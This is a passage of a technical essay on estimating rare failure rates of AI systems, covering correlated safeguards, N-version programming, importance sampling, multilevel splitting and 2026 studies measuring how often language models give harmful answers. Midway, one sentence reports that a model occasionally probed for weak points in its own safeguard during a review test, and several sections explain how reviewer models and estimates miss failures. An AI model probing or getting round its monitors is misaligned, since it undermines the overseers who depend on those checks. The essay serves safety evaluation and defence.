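Like the car makers, the coding assistant's developer could add a small filter that rejects any login code that doesn't call an approved password library. The filter would be a few hundred lines of ordinary code, so reviewers could read it and might reasonably become 90% sure that it has no faults. To support a claimed failure rate of p, they would then need about 0.75/p failure-free trials instead of 3/p, and there would be no lower limit on the rate they could claim. But this prior covers only the defects that the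 filter blocks. For example, the filter would accept a password check that calls the approved library but still lets in anyone who types a certain name.

The developer might instead point to a track record, for example that nine of the last ten versions had a failure rate below one in 10 million. Establishing that rate for a single version takes 30 million failure-free trials, so gathering this evidence takes far more testing than it saves unless it comes from ordinary use. Ladkin and Littlewood accept records of past use only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. For example, they describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular input switches on. The old records include no use of this mode, and a new customer who happens to send that input gets unpredicted failures.

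Littlewood recommends restarting the count of trials after an update, but a developer who is nearly certain that the new version is no worse than the old one may want to use the earlier evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new testing is needed at different levels of certainty. If the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. If the old version of the assistant passed 830,000 trials, the same formula requires about 240,000 new trials at 99% confidence and 2.2 million at 80%.

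At 80%, the developer would do better to assess the new version from scratch, if he could also defend the original 90% prior for it. Past a certain point, further successes by the old version increase the number of trials the new one needs. A nearly perfect record makes it more likely that the old version was extremely safe, and in the worst case it was safe for reasons the new one doesn't share.

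### Do the failure rates of two safeguards multiply?

Suppose that the assistant writes an insecure password check once in 1,000 requests, and that a second model reviews every answer and misses one insecure check in 1,000. An insecure check reaches the customer only if both fail:

P(both fail) = P(assistant fails) × P(reviewer fails, given that the assistant failed)

The joint rate is one in a million only if the reviewer misses one in 1,000 of the insecure checks that the assistant actually writes. If it misses 10% of them, the joint rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. If it misses all of them, the joint rate stays at the assistant's own rate of one in 1,000.

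A figure of 10% can easily arise without any link between the two models, because some requests are harder than others. Let q₁(x) and q₂(x) be the probabilities that each safeguard fails on request x. Even if the two fail independently on any given request, the joint failure rate is

Σ D(x) · q₁(x) · q₂(x) = p₁p₂ + Cov(q₁, q₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are their overall failure rates. The covariance is positive when both tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose that 1% of requests are hard, and that each safeguard fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each then has an overall failure rate of one in 1,000, but they fail together on one request in 10,000.

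To rule this out, the developer has to test the reviewer on the assistant's failures. By the zero-failure rule, the reviewer must catch all of about 3,000 failures to show at 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. The assistant fails once in 1,000 requests, so collecting 3,000 failures takes about three million ordinary trials, as many as testing the whole system directly. In general, the test requires 3/p₂ failures at 1/p₁ trials each, or 3/(p₁p₂) trials. Testing the reviewer separately therefore saves no trials unless the developer has a faster way to collect failures. He could ask programmers to write 3,000 insecure password checks by hand, but the reviewer may find planted defects easier to spot than the assistant's own.

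A weaker claim needs far fewer trials. If the reviewer catches all of 29 insecure checks, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. Collecting 29 insecure checks takes about 29,000 trials. If the assistant's own rate is known, this result supports a joint rate of roughly one in 10,000.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers have tried to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. A voting program compares the outputs and accepts the majority's answer. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows why this looks attractive. If three versions each fail on one input in a million (p = 10⁻⁶), and fail independently, at least two fail together on about 3p² of inputs, or three in a trillion.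 At one input per second, the system's probability of failing in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version first had to pass 200 typical inputs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million inputs drawn from a realistic distribution. According to Butler and Finelli, the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson found substantially more joint failures than independence would produce, and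 rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

The experiment shows only that multiplying the versions' failure rates gives too low a figure; extra versions may still be useful. Even a more favorable result could not have established independence for very reliable programs. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, so that independent failures would coincide about once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show none. An engineer who took that as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about 1,000.

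Language models have made N-version programming affordable. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes cost as a major past obstacle and reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from one specification. A vote among three versions still fails when two of them share a mistake. Versions from the same model probably share many mistakes, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same public code. A developer can check for shared mistakes by collecting cases where one model failed and counting how often another model also fails on them. Showing that the second model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of these cases again takes about 3,000 of them.

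A model can also look for weak points in its own safeguard, as GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally did in OpenAI's test of Auto-review. Measuring the reviewer on ordinary commands would not show how often this happens, because it depends on what the model does after the reviewer blocks it.

Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together. At Sizewell B, a simpler hardware system backs up the protection software. The original requirement for the software was one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. Bishop and colleagues recount that a review of the whole plant then found one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the hardware could support a stronger reliability claim. The coding assistant's developer could similarly pair the model with a conventional program that checks login code against fixed rules. The two would miss fewer of the same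 flaws than a pair of language models would, but the developer would still have to measure how many.

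## How can an event be measured that is too rare to observe?

Rare-event methods change the test so that failures appear more often. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the change. In multilevel splitting, the tester breaks the path to a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Both methods can cut the number of trials a thousandfold or more, but they can also produce an estimated failure rate that looks precise and is much too low.

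### Importance sampling

Suppose the coding assistant fails mostly on requests that come with old code. The developer could fill the test with such requests, but the share of failures would be higher than in real use. If these requests are 100 times as common in the test as in real use, each failure on them should count as a hundredth of a failure.

As before, D(x) is the share of requests that are x, and q(x) is the probability that the answer to x fails. Write G(x) for the proposal, the distribution from which the tester actually draws. Each trial gets the weight w(x) = D(x)/G(x), and the estimated failure rate after n trials is

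p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is 1 if trial i fails and 0 if it doesn't. On average, one trial contributes

Σ G(x) · [D(x)/G(x)] · q(x) = Σ D(x) · q(x) = p

The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over many repeated tests equals the true failure rate. Because G cancels out, this holds for any proposal that can produce every input on which the system may fail.

The proposal does affect the variance, which for a single trial is

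Σ [D(x)²/G(x)] · q(x) − p²

and for the average of n trials is 1/n of that. The sum becomes enormous if the proposal hardly ever produces an input that accounts for many of the failures in real use.

For a system whose output depends only on the input, the ideal proposal draws only inputs that fail, with G(x) = D(x)/p. Every trial then fails with weight p, so one trial would give the answer. But to construct this proposal, the tester must already know which inputs fail and what p is. When the output is also random, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the best proposal is proportional to D(x) · √q(x). For example, if two inputs are equally common but one fails 100 times as often, the tester should draw that one only ten times as often.

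### A one-in-a-million event in 540 draws

A standard normal variable follows a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It exceeds 4.753 about once in a million draws, so plain sampling needs about 100 million draws to measure this rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

Suppose the tester draws from a bell curve centered at 4.753 instead. About half of the draws now exceed the threshold. The weight of a value x is the ratio of the heights of the two curves:

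w(x) = exp(−4.753x + 4.753²/2)

The importance weight is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ at the threshold and falls quickly above it. The variance of a single draw's contribution is about 5.4p², so the relative standard error after n draws is √(5.4/n). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 540 draws, roughly 185,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

### The failure region that nobody sampled

Suppose that values below −4.753 are failures too, which doubles the true rate to two in a million. A draw from the curve centered at 4.753 lands in this lower region with a probability of about 10⁻²¹. So in practice, 540 draws will give the same estimate as before, one in a million with an error bar of 10%.

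The estimate is still unbiased. If a draw landed in the lower region, its weight would be at least 5 × 10¹⁴, and the estimated failure probability would be about a trillion. Such results are just frequent enough to raise the average estimate over all possible tests to two in a million. The true variance is therefore huge, but the tester has to estimate it from the same 540 draws, none of which landed in the lower region.

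| Failures | Center of the proposal | True rate per million | Typical result of 540 draws, per million | Draws needed for 10% error | Draws needed by plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.753 | 4.753 | 1 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 540 | 100 million |
| Above 4.753 or below −4.753 | 4.753 | 2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | about 10²³ | 50 million |
| Above 4.753 or below −4.753 | half of the draws at each threshold | 2 | 2.0 ± 0.2 | 540 | 50 million |

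The mixture in the last row solves the problem, but only for a tester who knows that there is a second region.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. As the failure thresholds move further out, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error that the tester measures almost always stays modest. They also ran a two-dimensional example with two separate failure regions and probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. One method they tried was the cross-entropy method, which fits a proposal step by step to the failures found so far. When they restricted the proposal to a single bell curve, the method found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though the measured relative error was mostly below 5%. With two bell curves, it performed well.

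### What the effective sample size can and can't reveal

Testers often check importance sampling with the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread. Writing zᵢ for the weight of trial i if it failed and 0 if it didn't, one version is

n_eff = (Σ zᵢ)² / Σ zᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of failures if they all have the same weight, and it approaches 1 if a single failure has nearly all the weight. In the first normal example, about 270 of the 540 draws fail and the effective sample size is about 85, so the estimate is about as precise as one based on 85 equally weighted failures. If the effective sample size is very low, a second test would probably give a quite different estimate.

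A high effective sample size is much less informative, because the formula includes only inputs the tester has drawn. It would still be about 85 even if inputs in the lower region also counted as failures. Yang and colleagues, who use the effective sample size to guide their search for a proposal, describe it as a diagnostic of the observed weights.

Another possible check is whether the weights of all draws, failed or not, average 1. It can't distinguish between a proposal that skips only safe inputs and one that also skips failures, because skipping either kind of input lowers the average. A good proposal should avoid safe inputs, and the ideal one never draws any. In the normal example, the weights would usually average far less than 1 because the proposal rarely produces values near zero, where most ordinary draws lie.

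### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't require the tester to design a proposal. It expresses the failure rate as a product of larger probabilities, each for getting one level closer to failure once the previous level has been reached. For the normal variable, the levels 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 divide one in a million into six steps of one in ten. The procedure is as follows:

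1. Draw 10,000 ordinary values and keep the highest 1,000, which will be those above about 1.28.
2. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 values again.
3. Move each copy in small random steps, and reject any step that would take it below 1.28. A further acceptance rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the values in their original proportions above that level.
4. Keep the highest tenth of the new values, which will be those above about 2.33, and repeat until the level reaches 4.753.

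After six rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The tester doesn't need to know the levels in advance, because each one is the cut-off for the top tenth of the current values. In the last round, the tester calculates the share of values that have crossed the failure threshold.

If all the values in a round were independent, 5,400 per round, or 32,400 in total, would give a relative error of 10%. Reaching the same error for a one-in-a-billion event would take nine rounds and about 73,000 values, compared with 100 billion for plain sampling. In practice the method needs more runs of the system than this, because copies of the same survivor start out identical and each small step that separates them takes another run.

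The method needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, so that the tester can tell which of the safe runs came closest. In a driving simulation, the score could be based on the smallest distance between two cars. A judge who only calls a password check secure or insecure provides no such score. All the secure answers would be tied, so the first level would be as rare as the failure.

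According to Yang and colleagues, a perfect score for a language model would be the probability that its answer will end in failure, given what it has written so far. Computing this score requires a sum over every possible continuation. GPT-2, a small early model, has about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations for an answer of only ten pieces of text. Before the model has written anything, the score is the failure rate itself, so computing it means solving the original problem.

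The score also has to rise toward every kind of failure. If failures lie both far above and far below zero, a tester who ranks normal draws by their value discards the lower failure region in the first round. Ranking them by their distance from zero would find both regions. In Arief and colleagues' two-dimensional example, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

### Tests of classifiers, agents and simulated cars

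Researchers applied both methods to neural networks several years before they applied them to large language models. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used splitting to estimate how often small random changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier gives each possible label a number and chooses the label with the highest, so a natural score is the highest number given to a wrong label minus the number given to the right one. This score is negative while the classifier is right and reaches zero when it makes a mistake.

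They also tested a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods could determine whether each of 500 properties of this network could ever be violated, and 172 could. Splitting found violations of all 172. Plain sampling missed eight of them even with ten billion samples, and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. For a larger image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and plain sampling took about an hour.

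Splitting is unbiased only if the small random steps reproduce the right distribution at every level, and they do so only approximately. Webb and colleagues found that the bias increased when they kept more than a tenth of the values in each round. They also had to make the program stop and return zero below a chosen probability, because it would otherwise run forever on a network that never fails. They warn that a low failure rate under random changes may mean little if an adversary chooses the inputs.

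Uesato and colleagues tested trained agents whose runs were scored only as failures or successes, so they couldn't measure how close a run came to failing. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting position, using data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often. The tester draws a starting position from the usual distribution, accepts it with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted failure probability, and runs the agent only from accepted positions.

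This reduced the median number of episodes needed to find one failure from 110,000 to 33. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of tests took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. That reduction is proportionally much smaller because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways similar to its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues argue that missing a kind of failure would have made the variance very large, but the normal example shows that a tester might never see that happen. Their comparison with 20 million ordinary episodes is better evidence. However, an estimate that missed half of the failures would still fall within their limit of a factor of three, although they report that stricter limits gave similar results.

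The coding assistant's developer could use the same approach. A program that takes little compute would score millions of stored customer requests for risk, and the assistant and its reviewers would process only the accepted ones. The developer wouldn't need a formula for how often each request occurs, since the weights depend only on the acceptance probabilities.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested self-driving cars by altering the behavior of the surrounding traffic. The other vehicles mostly drive as vehicles do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The weight of a test is the product of the weights of all the maneuvers in it. Such products easily become very large, since a factor of 1.01 at each of 1,000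 steps multiplies to about 21,000. Intervening at only a few critical moments keeps most of the factors at 1.

In simulated 400-meter tests on a two-lane highway, altering the traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test, a factor of about 20,000. The number of tests needed for a precision of 30% fell by a factor of only 2,100. Plain sampling reaches that precision after about 30 crashes, but sampling with altered traffic took about 290 because those crashes had unequal weights.

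| System | Precision | Ordinary runs | Runs with importance sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving agent | within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 15 times |
| Simulated humanoid | within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |
| Simulated car, two-lane highway | within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated car, roundabout | within 30% | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
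| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | within 30% | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | within 30% | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Feng and colleagues checked the highway result against 234 million ordinary simulated tests, and the weighted crash rates agreed for each type of crash. Nobody could run 25 million tests with a real car, so the largest reductions in testing shown in the table are the least well checked. An alternative way of training the traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, yet the crash rate estimated from it was too low. The tests also varied only the traffic and the roads, leaving out conditions such as the weather.

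Recent work tries to avoid missing failure regions and to work without a score. Helal and Elvira (2025) point out in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* that a single proposal, updated repeatedly toward the best sample, can settle on one kind of failure. They combine splitting with several proposals that adapt simultaneously, and weight each sample by the average of all the proposals. Yang and colleagues keep a yes-or-no definition of failure but guide the search with a separate, smoother signal, which let them estimate the probability of language-model events as rare as one in a billion.

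### An unbiased estimate is not an upper bound

A buyer wants to know that the failure rate is below one in a million, but an unbiased estimate doesn't guarantee that. In the normal example with two failure regions, almost every test gives an estimate of half the true rate.

An unbiased estimate does support a lower bound on the failure rate. The estimate can't be negative, so if it reached 20 times the true rate in more than 5% of tests, its average would be higher than the true rate. A tester who gets an estimate of 20 per million can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at least one per million. There is no similar limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true rate, so importance sampling can show that a failure rate is too high more easily than that it is low enough.

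An upper bound is harder to establish. If all possible inputs are divided into a million groups that are equally common in real use, any proposal gives at least one group no more than a millionth of the draws. If the system fails only on that group, a tester needs about three million independent draws for a 95% chance of finding a failure, as many as with plain sampling. To get a guarantee with fewer draws, the tester has to assume something about where the failures are.

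Arief and colleagues assume that the failure region is orthogonally monotone, which means that if the inputs measure how extreme a situation is, increasing any of them never turns a failure into a safe run. So if one run is safe, every less extreme situation is safe too. The method counts everything else as a failure, so it never underestimates the failure region. A neural network smooths the boundary of this enlarged region without excluding any of the true failure region. An optimizer then finds the most likely point in each part of the enlarged region, and the proposal centers a bell curve on each point. The result is an upper bound on the failure rate, apart from a small sampling error.

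In Arief and colleagues' driving example, a car follows another whose driver accelerates or brakes at random 15 times in a minute. Checking whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 simulated runs, or about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. But their theory assumes that the problem is monotone and that the random inputs follow a normal distribution, and they describe this example only as close to monotone. It is hard to see how the coding assistant's developer could describe requests by numbers that make the problem monotone, because adding a sentence to a request can make the answer either safer or more dangerous. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the method that also aims at bounds.

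Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the failure region. They draw a share α of the inputs from a distribution aimed at likely failures and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), so no unseen failure can have an enormous weight. With probability at least 1 − β,

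p ≤ p̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β)/n) + 7 · ln(2/β) / [3(n − 1)(1 − α)]

where V is the variance measured among the weighted results. The bound holds for any number of independent runs, provided the tester can compute the exact probability of each input under both distributions. The developer has a sample of customers' requests, but no formula for their probabilities.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on systems that fail about 1% of the time. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from counting failures in plain sampling. For a failure rate of one in a million, the last term of the formula alone requires more than 8.6 million runs at 95% confidence, even if no run fails and the measured variance is zero. This is nearly three times as many runs as the plain test requires.

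## How often would a language model give a harmful answer to the same prompt?

If a tester repeatedly sends a language model the same prompt x, the only randomness is in the model's choice of words. The failure rate q(x) is the probability that the answer fails. Importance sampling suits this problem better than a stream of customer requests, because a developer can compute the exact probability of any answer but has no formula for the probability of a request. In 2026 several groups used this to estimate rates that plain sampling can barely measure. They could check their estimates for rates down to about one in 10,000 for harmful answers, one in 100,000 for insecure code, and one in a billion for the appearance of a chosen word.

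### Why long answers make the weights unstable

A model draws its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities. The proposal is an altered version of the model that fails more often, so the importance weight of an answer y is also a product, with one ratio per token:

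w(y) = P(y)/G(y) = Π P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / G(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here P stands for the original model and G for the altered one.

Yang and colleagues split the estimate's error into two parts. If a share r of the altered model's answers fail, the squared relative standard error after n answers is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + V/r]

where V is the variance of the failing answers' weights divided by the square of their average. Making failures more common reduces the error, but only if the weights stay similar. If all failing answers had the same weight and half of the altered model's answers failed, 100 answers would give an error of 10%.

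V grows quickly with the length of the answer. Suppose the ratio at each token in failing answers varies by about 10%, independently of the other tokens. V is then about 0.65 for an answer of 50 tokens, 150 for 500 tokens and 5 × 10²¹ for 5,000 tokens. If half of the altered model's answers fail, reducing the error to 10% takes about 230 answers at 50 tokens, 30,000 at 500 tokens and 10²⁴ at 5,000 tokens. A tester who draws far fewer answers will usually get an estimate that is much too low.

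Angell and colleagues limit the problem in two ways. One is to let the altered model write only the first few tokens before the original model takes over, which makes every later ratio exactly 1. This should work best for failures that depend on the opening words, such as a failure to refuse. The other is to blend the two models' probabilities at every token. With an equal blend, no token's ratio can exceed 2, but the product over 50 tokens can still reach 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵.

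### Asking for the same thing 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues tested how much can be missed by checking only a single answer. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they compared one greedy answer, generated by choosing the most likely token at every step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

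| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Each percentage is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. A request with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being included, and it then counts as much as a request that the model always answers harmfully. False alarms by the automatic judge may explain some of the increase, but they are unlikely to explain most of it for Llama-3.1-8B, since the same judge flagged none of Olmo's answers to 82% of the requests.

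The number of samples changed which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful answers to more.

Plain sampling took more than three million answers per model, so Angell and colleagues turned to importance sampling. They produce the altered model by steering, or shifting the original model's internal activations while it writes. They use the cross-entropy method to set how strongly to steer, when to switch to the original model and how much to blend the two. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests, then use a single altered model for all of them. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For a failure rate of around one in 10,000, about 500 answers were enough.

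The comparison is weakest at the lowest rates. At a rate of one in 10,000, the reference test of 10,000 answers would contain one harmful answer on average. Finding one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate from 2.5 to 560 in a million. Angell and colleagues also leave out requests for which the reference test found no harmful answers, so no estimate below one in 10,000 has a direct check. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for a request to Phi-4.

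The method also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and inventing facts. For each fault, the researchers tested two of the models on 20 harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling for every number of answers they tried, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer fault.

### What a change of wording does

A failure rate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. Rewording often changed the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

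Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, but to 61% when each was replaced with the rewording that had the highest estimated rate of harmful answers. The coding assistant's developer therefore can't test one wording of a request for a password check and assume that another customer's wording is equally safe.

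A tester who has estimated the failure rates of many requests can try to predict the highest rate among new ones. If a share F of requests have failure rates at or below some threshold, the probability that at least one of n new requests has a rate above it is 1 − Fⁿ. Angell and colleagues measured F on 30% of the rewordings, and their predictions for the other 70% were good. But they appear to have divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every new request was a variant of one already measured, and customers' requests would be harder to predict.

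### Training the proposal

Steering requires examples of the failure, which are hard to collect if the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues' Iterative Unalignment method instead trains an altered copy of the model, using a signal that is easier to observe than the failure. For an agent that might delete important data, the signal could be the probability that the agent writes a delete command.

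In each of 300 training rounds, the altered model writes 128 answers. The program then adjusts the model's weights to increase the signal, with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. The penalty becomes stronger in the next round if the effective sample size falls too low, and weaker if the sample size is higher than necessary. Because the penalty covers every token the model could have written at each step, it provides information even when no answer fails, but it can't restore a kind of failure that the signal ignores. After training, the altered model stays fixed and writes new answers, which the tester reweights as usual.

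Yang and colleagues evaluated 319 events, none of which was a harmful answer. In most events, a chosen token appeared somewhere in a continuation of "Once upon a time". In others, several tokens appeared together or a simple profanity score exceeded a threshold. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion.

These events have the advantage that their true rates are measurable. For a token v, each ordinary continuation contributes the sum

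Σ P(v | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

up to the step at which v first appears, or to the end if it never does. The average of these sums is the probability that v appears. A continuation without v still contributes the small probability that v had at every step, so the tester doesn't have to wait for the event. About a million continuations measured a rate of 1.1 in a billion with a standard error of 1.3%. Counting occurrences would take about 100 billion continuations for an error of 10%.

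For GPT-2 events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment took on average more than 800 times less computing time than plain sampling, including training. This held at every level of accuracy the researchers plotted. For continuations of 50 tokens, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 sampled answers after training for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate, compared with 92 million for plain sampling.

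The remaining errors are large for a purchase contract. For GPT-2 events with true rates between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true rate, using only 128 answers after training. The estimate for a true rate of one in 100 million could therefore be anywhere from one in 1.5 billion to one in seven million. This is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in 100,000, but not to decide whether a product just meets a limit of one in a million.

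The savings also shrank for more complicated events. For three given words appearing in any order, which happened about four times in a million, the method needed 196 times fewer answers but only 11 times less computing time. For combinations more common than about one in 10,000, training took more computing time than it saved. For single-token events with similar rates, the method needed about four times as many answers with Gemma-2 as with GPT-2.

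The probability of a harmful answer would probably be even harder to estimate, because these tests used a signal that pointed directly at the event. In a small additional experiment, Yang and colleagues kept a proposal trained for one token but changed the event to allow alternative tokens or require extra ones, and the error rose in both cases. A signal for insecure login code would have to cover every kind of defect on the reviewers' checklist, or the estimate could miss some of them.

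### Rewriting one answer many times

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov-chain method that doesn't require building an altered model. The method starts from an ordinary answer, cuts it at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. It then scores both versions and accepts the new one with a probability that favors higher scores, so high-scoring answers become more common over many steps. The researchers run chains with different strengths of this preference and combine them by reweighting to recover the original probabilities. Their experiments measured properties such as readability, using a model trained on simple children's stories.

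Yang and colleagues tested this method on five GPT-2 events with ten-token continuations, using 128,000 answers for each event. This gave it a somewhat larger computing budget than their own method needed.

| True rate | Iterative Unalignment | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
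| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The Markov chains never found the three rarest events. The developers of a rival method ran this test, and they did not tune how strongly the chains favored each event. In the two cases where the chains found the event, they had made it only about two and six times as common, so a stronger preference might have done better. The results still show that a chain can miss an event completely without the usual convergence checks detecting a problem.

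Yang and colleagues also tried a method similar to multilevel splitting, which they applied to partly written answers. It was slightly less efficient than plain sampling on ten events with rates between one in a million and one in a billion. The copied partial answers soon concentrated on a few openings, so the answers that followed varied too little.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), estimate the failure rate without importance weights. They use a second version of the model that seldom refuses harmful requests, and blend the two versions' logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

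logits(α) = α · logits(original) + (1 − α) · logits(less safe)

The blend is the less safe model at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The researchers measure the failure rate at several values of α where failures are common. They find that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line once the rate is below 50%, so they extend the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate were 10% at α = 0.5, 1% at α = 0.7 and 0.1% at α = 0.9, the estimate for the original model would be about 0.03%.

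Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They chose harmful requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 rollouts and tried to predict which would produce at least one in 100,000. Their method ranked the requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. This comparison measures how well the method separates requests that sometimes fail from requests that never did. Estimates that were all ten times too high would produce the same ranking, so the result doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are.

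Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling used the less safe model unchanged as its proposal. Angell and colleagues tune their proposal to keep the weights stable, so the test doesn't show that extrapolation is better than their version.

No theorem guarantees that the trend is a straight line, and extrapolating from one can miss a second kind of failure. For example, one kind might fall from 10% in the less safe model to one in 10 million in the original, while another falls only from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Near the less safe model, almost all failures are of the first kind, so a line fitted there predicts a rate of about one in 10 million for the original. The true rate is about 100 times higher.

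### Estimating the slope from one batch

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, also extends a straight line but needs only one batch of judged answers. It compares a model before and after fine-tuning, the extra training meant to make a failure rarer. The change in each token's log-probability between the two shows what the fine-tuning did, and ALE reverses this change:

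log G_α(u) = log P_before(u) + α · d(u) − constant

d(u) = log P_before(u) − log P_after(u)

The constant makes the probabilities of all tokens u add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier model. Positive values make the suppressed failure more common. In the secret-token example with Qwen3-8B, the altered model at α = 4.5 wrote the insecure version in 124 of 1,024 answers.

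A line requires a slope as well as a rate. The failure rate at α is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average slope of the failing answers' log-probabilities. For one answer, that slope is

s(y) = Σ [d(yₜ) − average of d over all possible tokens at step t]

where the average uses the altered model's probabilities. ALE computes s(y) for each failing answer in the batch and averages the results to get ŝ. With m failures among n answers at the chosen value α*, the estimated failure rate at another value β is

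p̂(β) = (m/n) · exp[(β − α*) · ŝ]

In the example, m/n is 12.1% and the fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away from α*. If the slope ŝ were 1.5 (an invented figure), the estimated rate would be about 3.2 in 100,000. A slope 10% steeper would reduce it to 1.4 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope can change the estimate by more than half.

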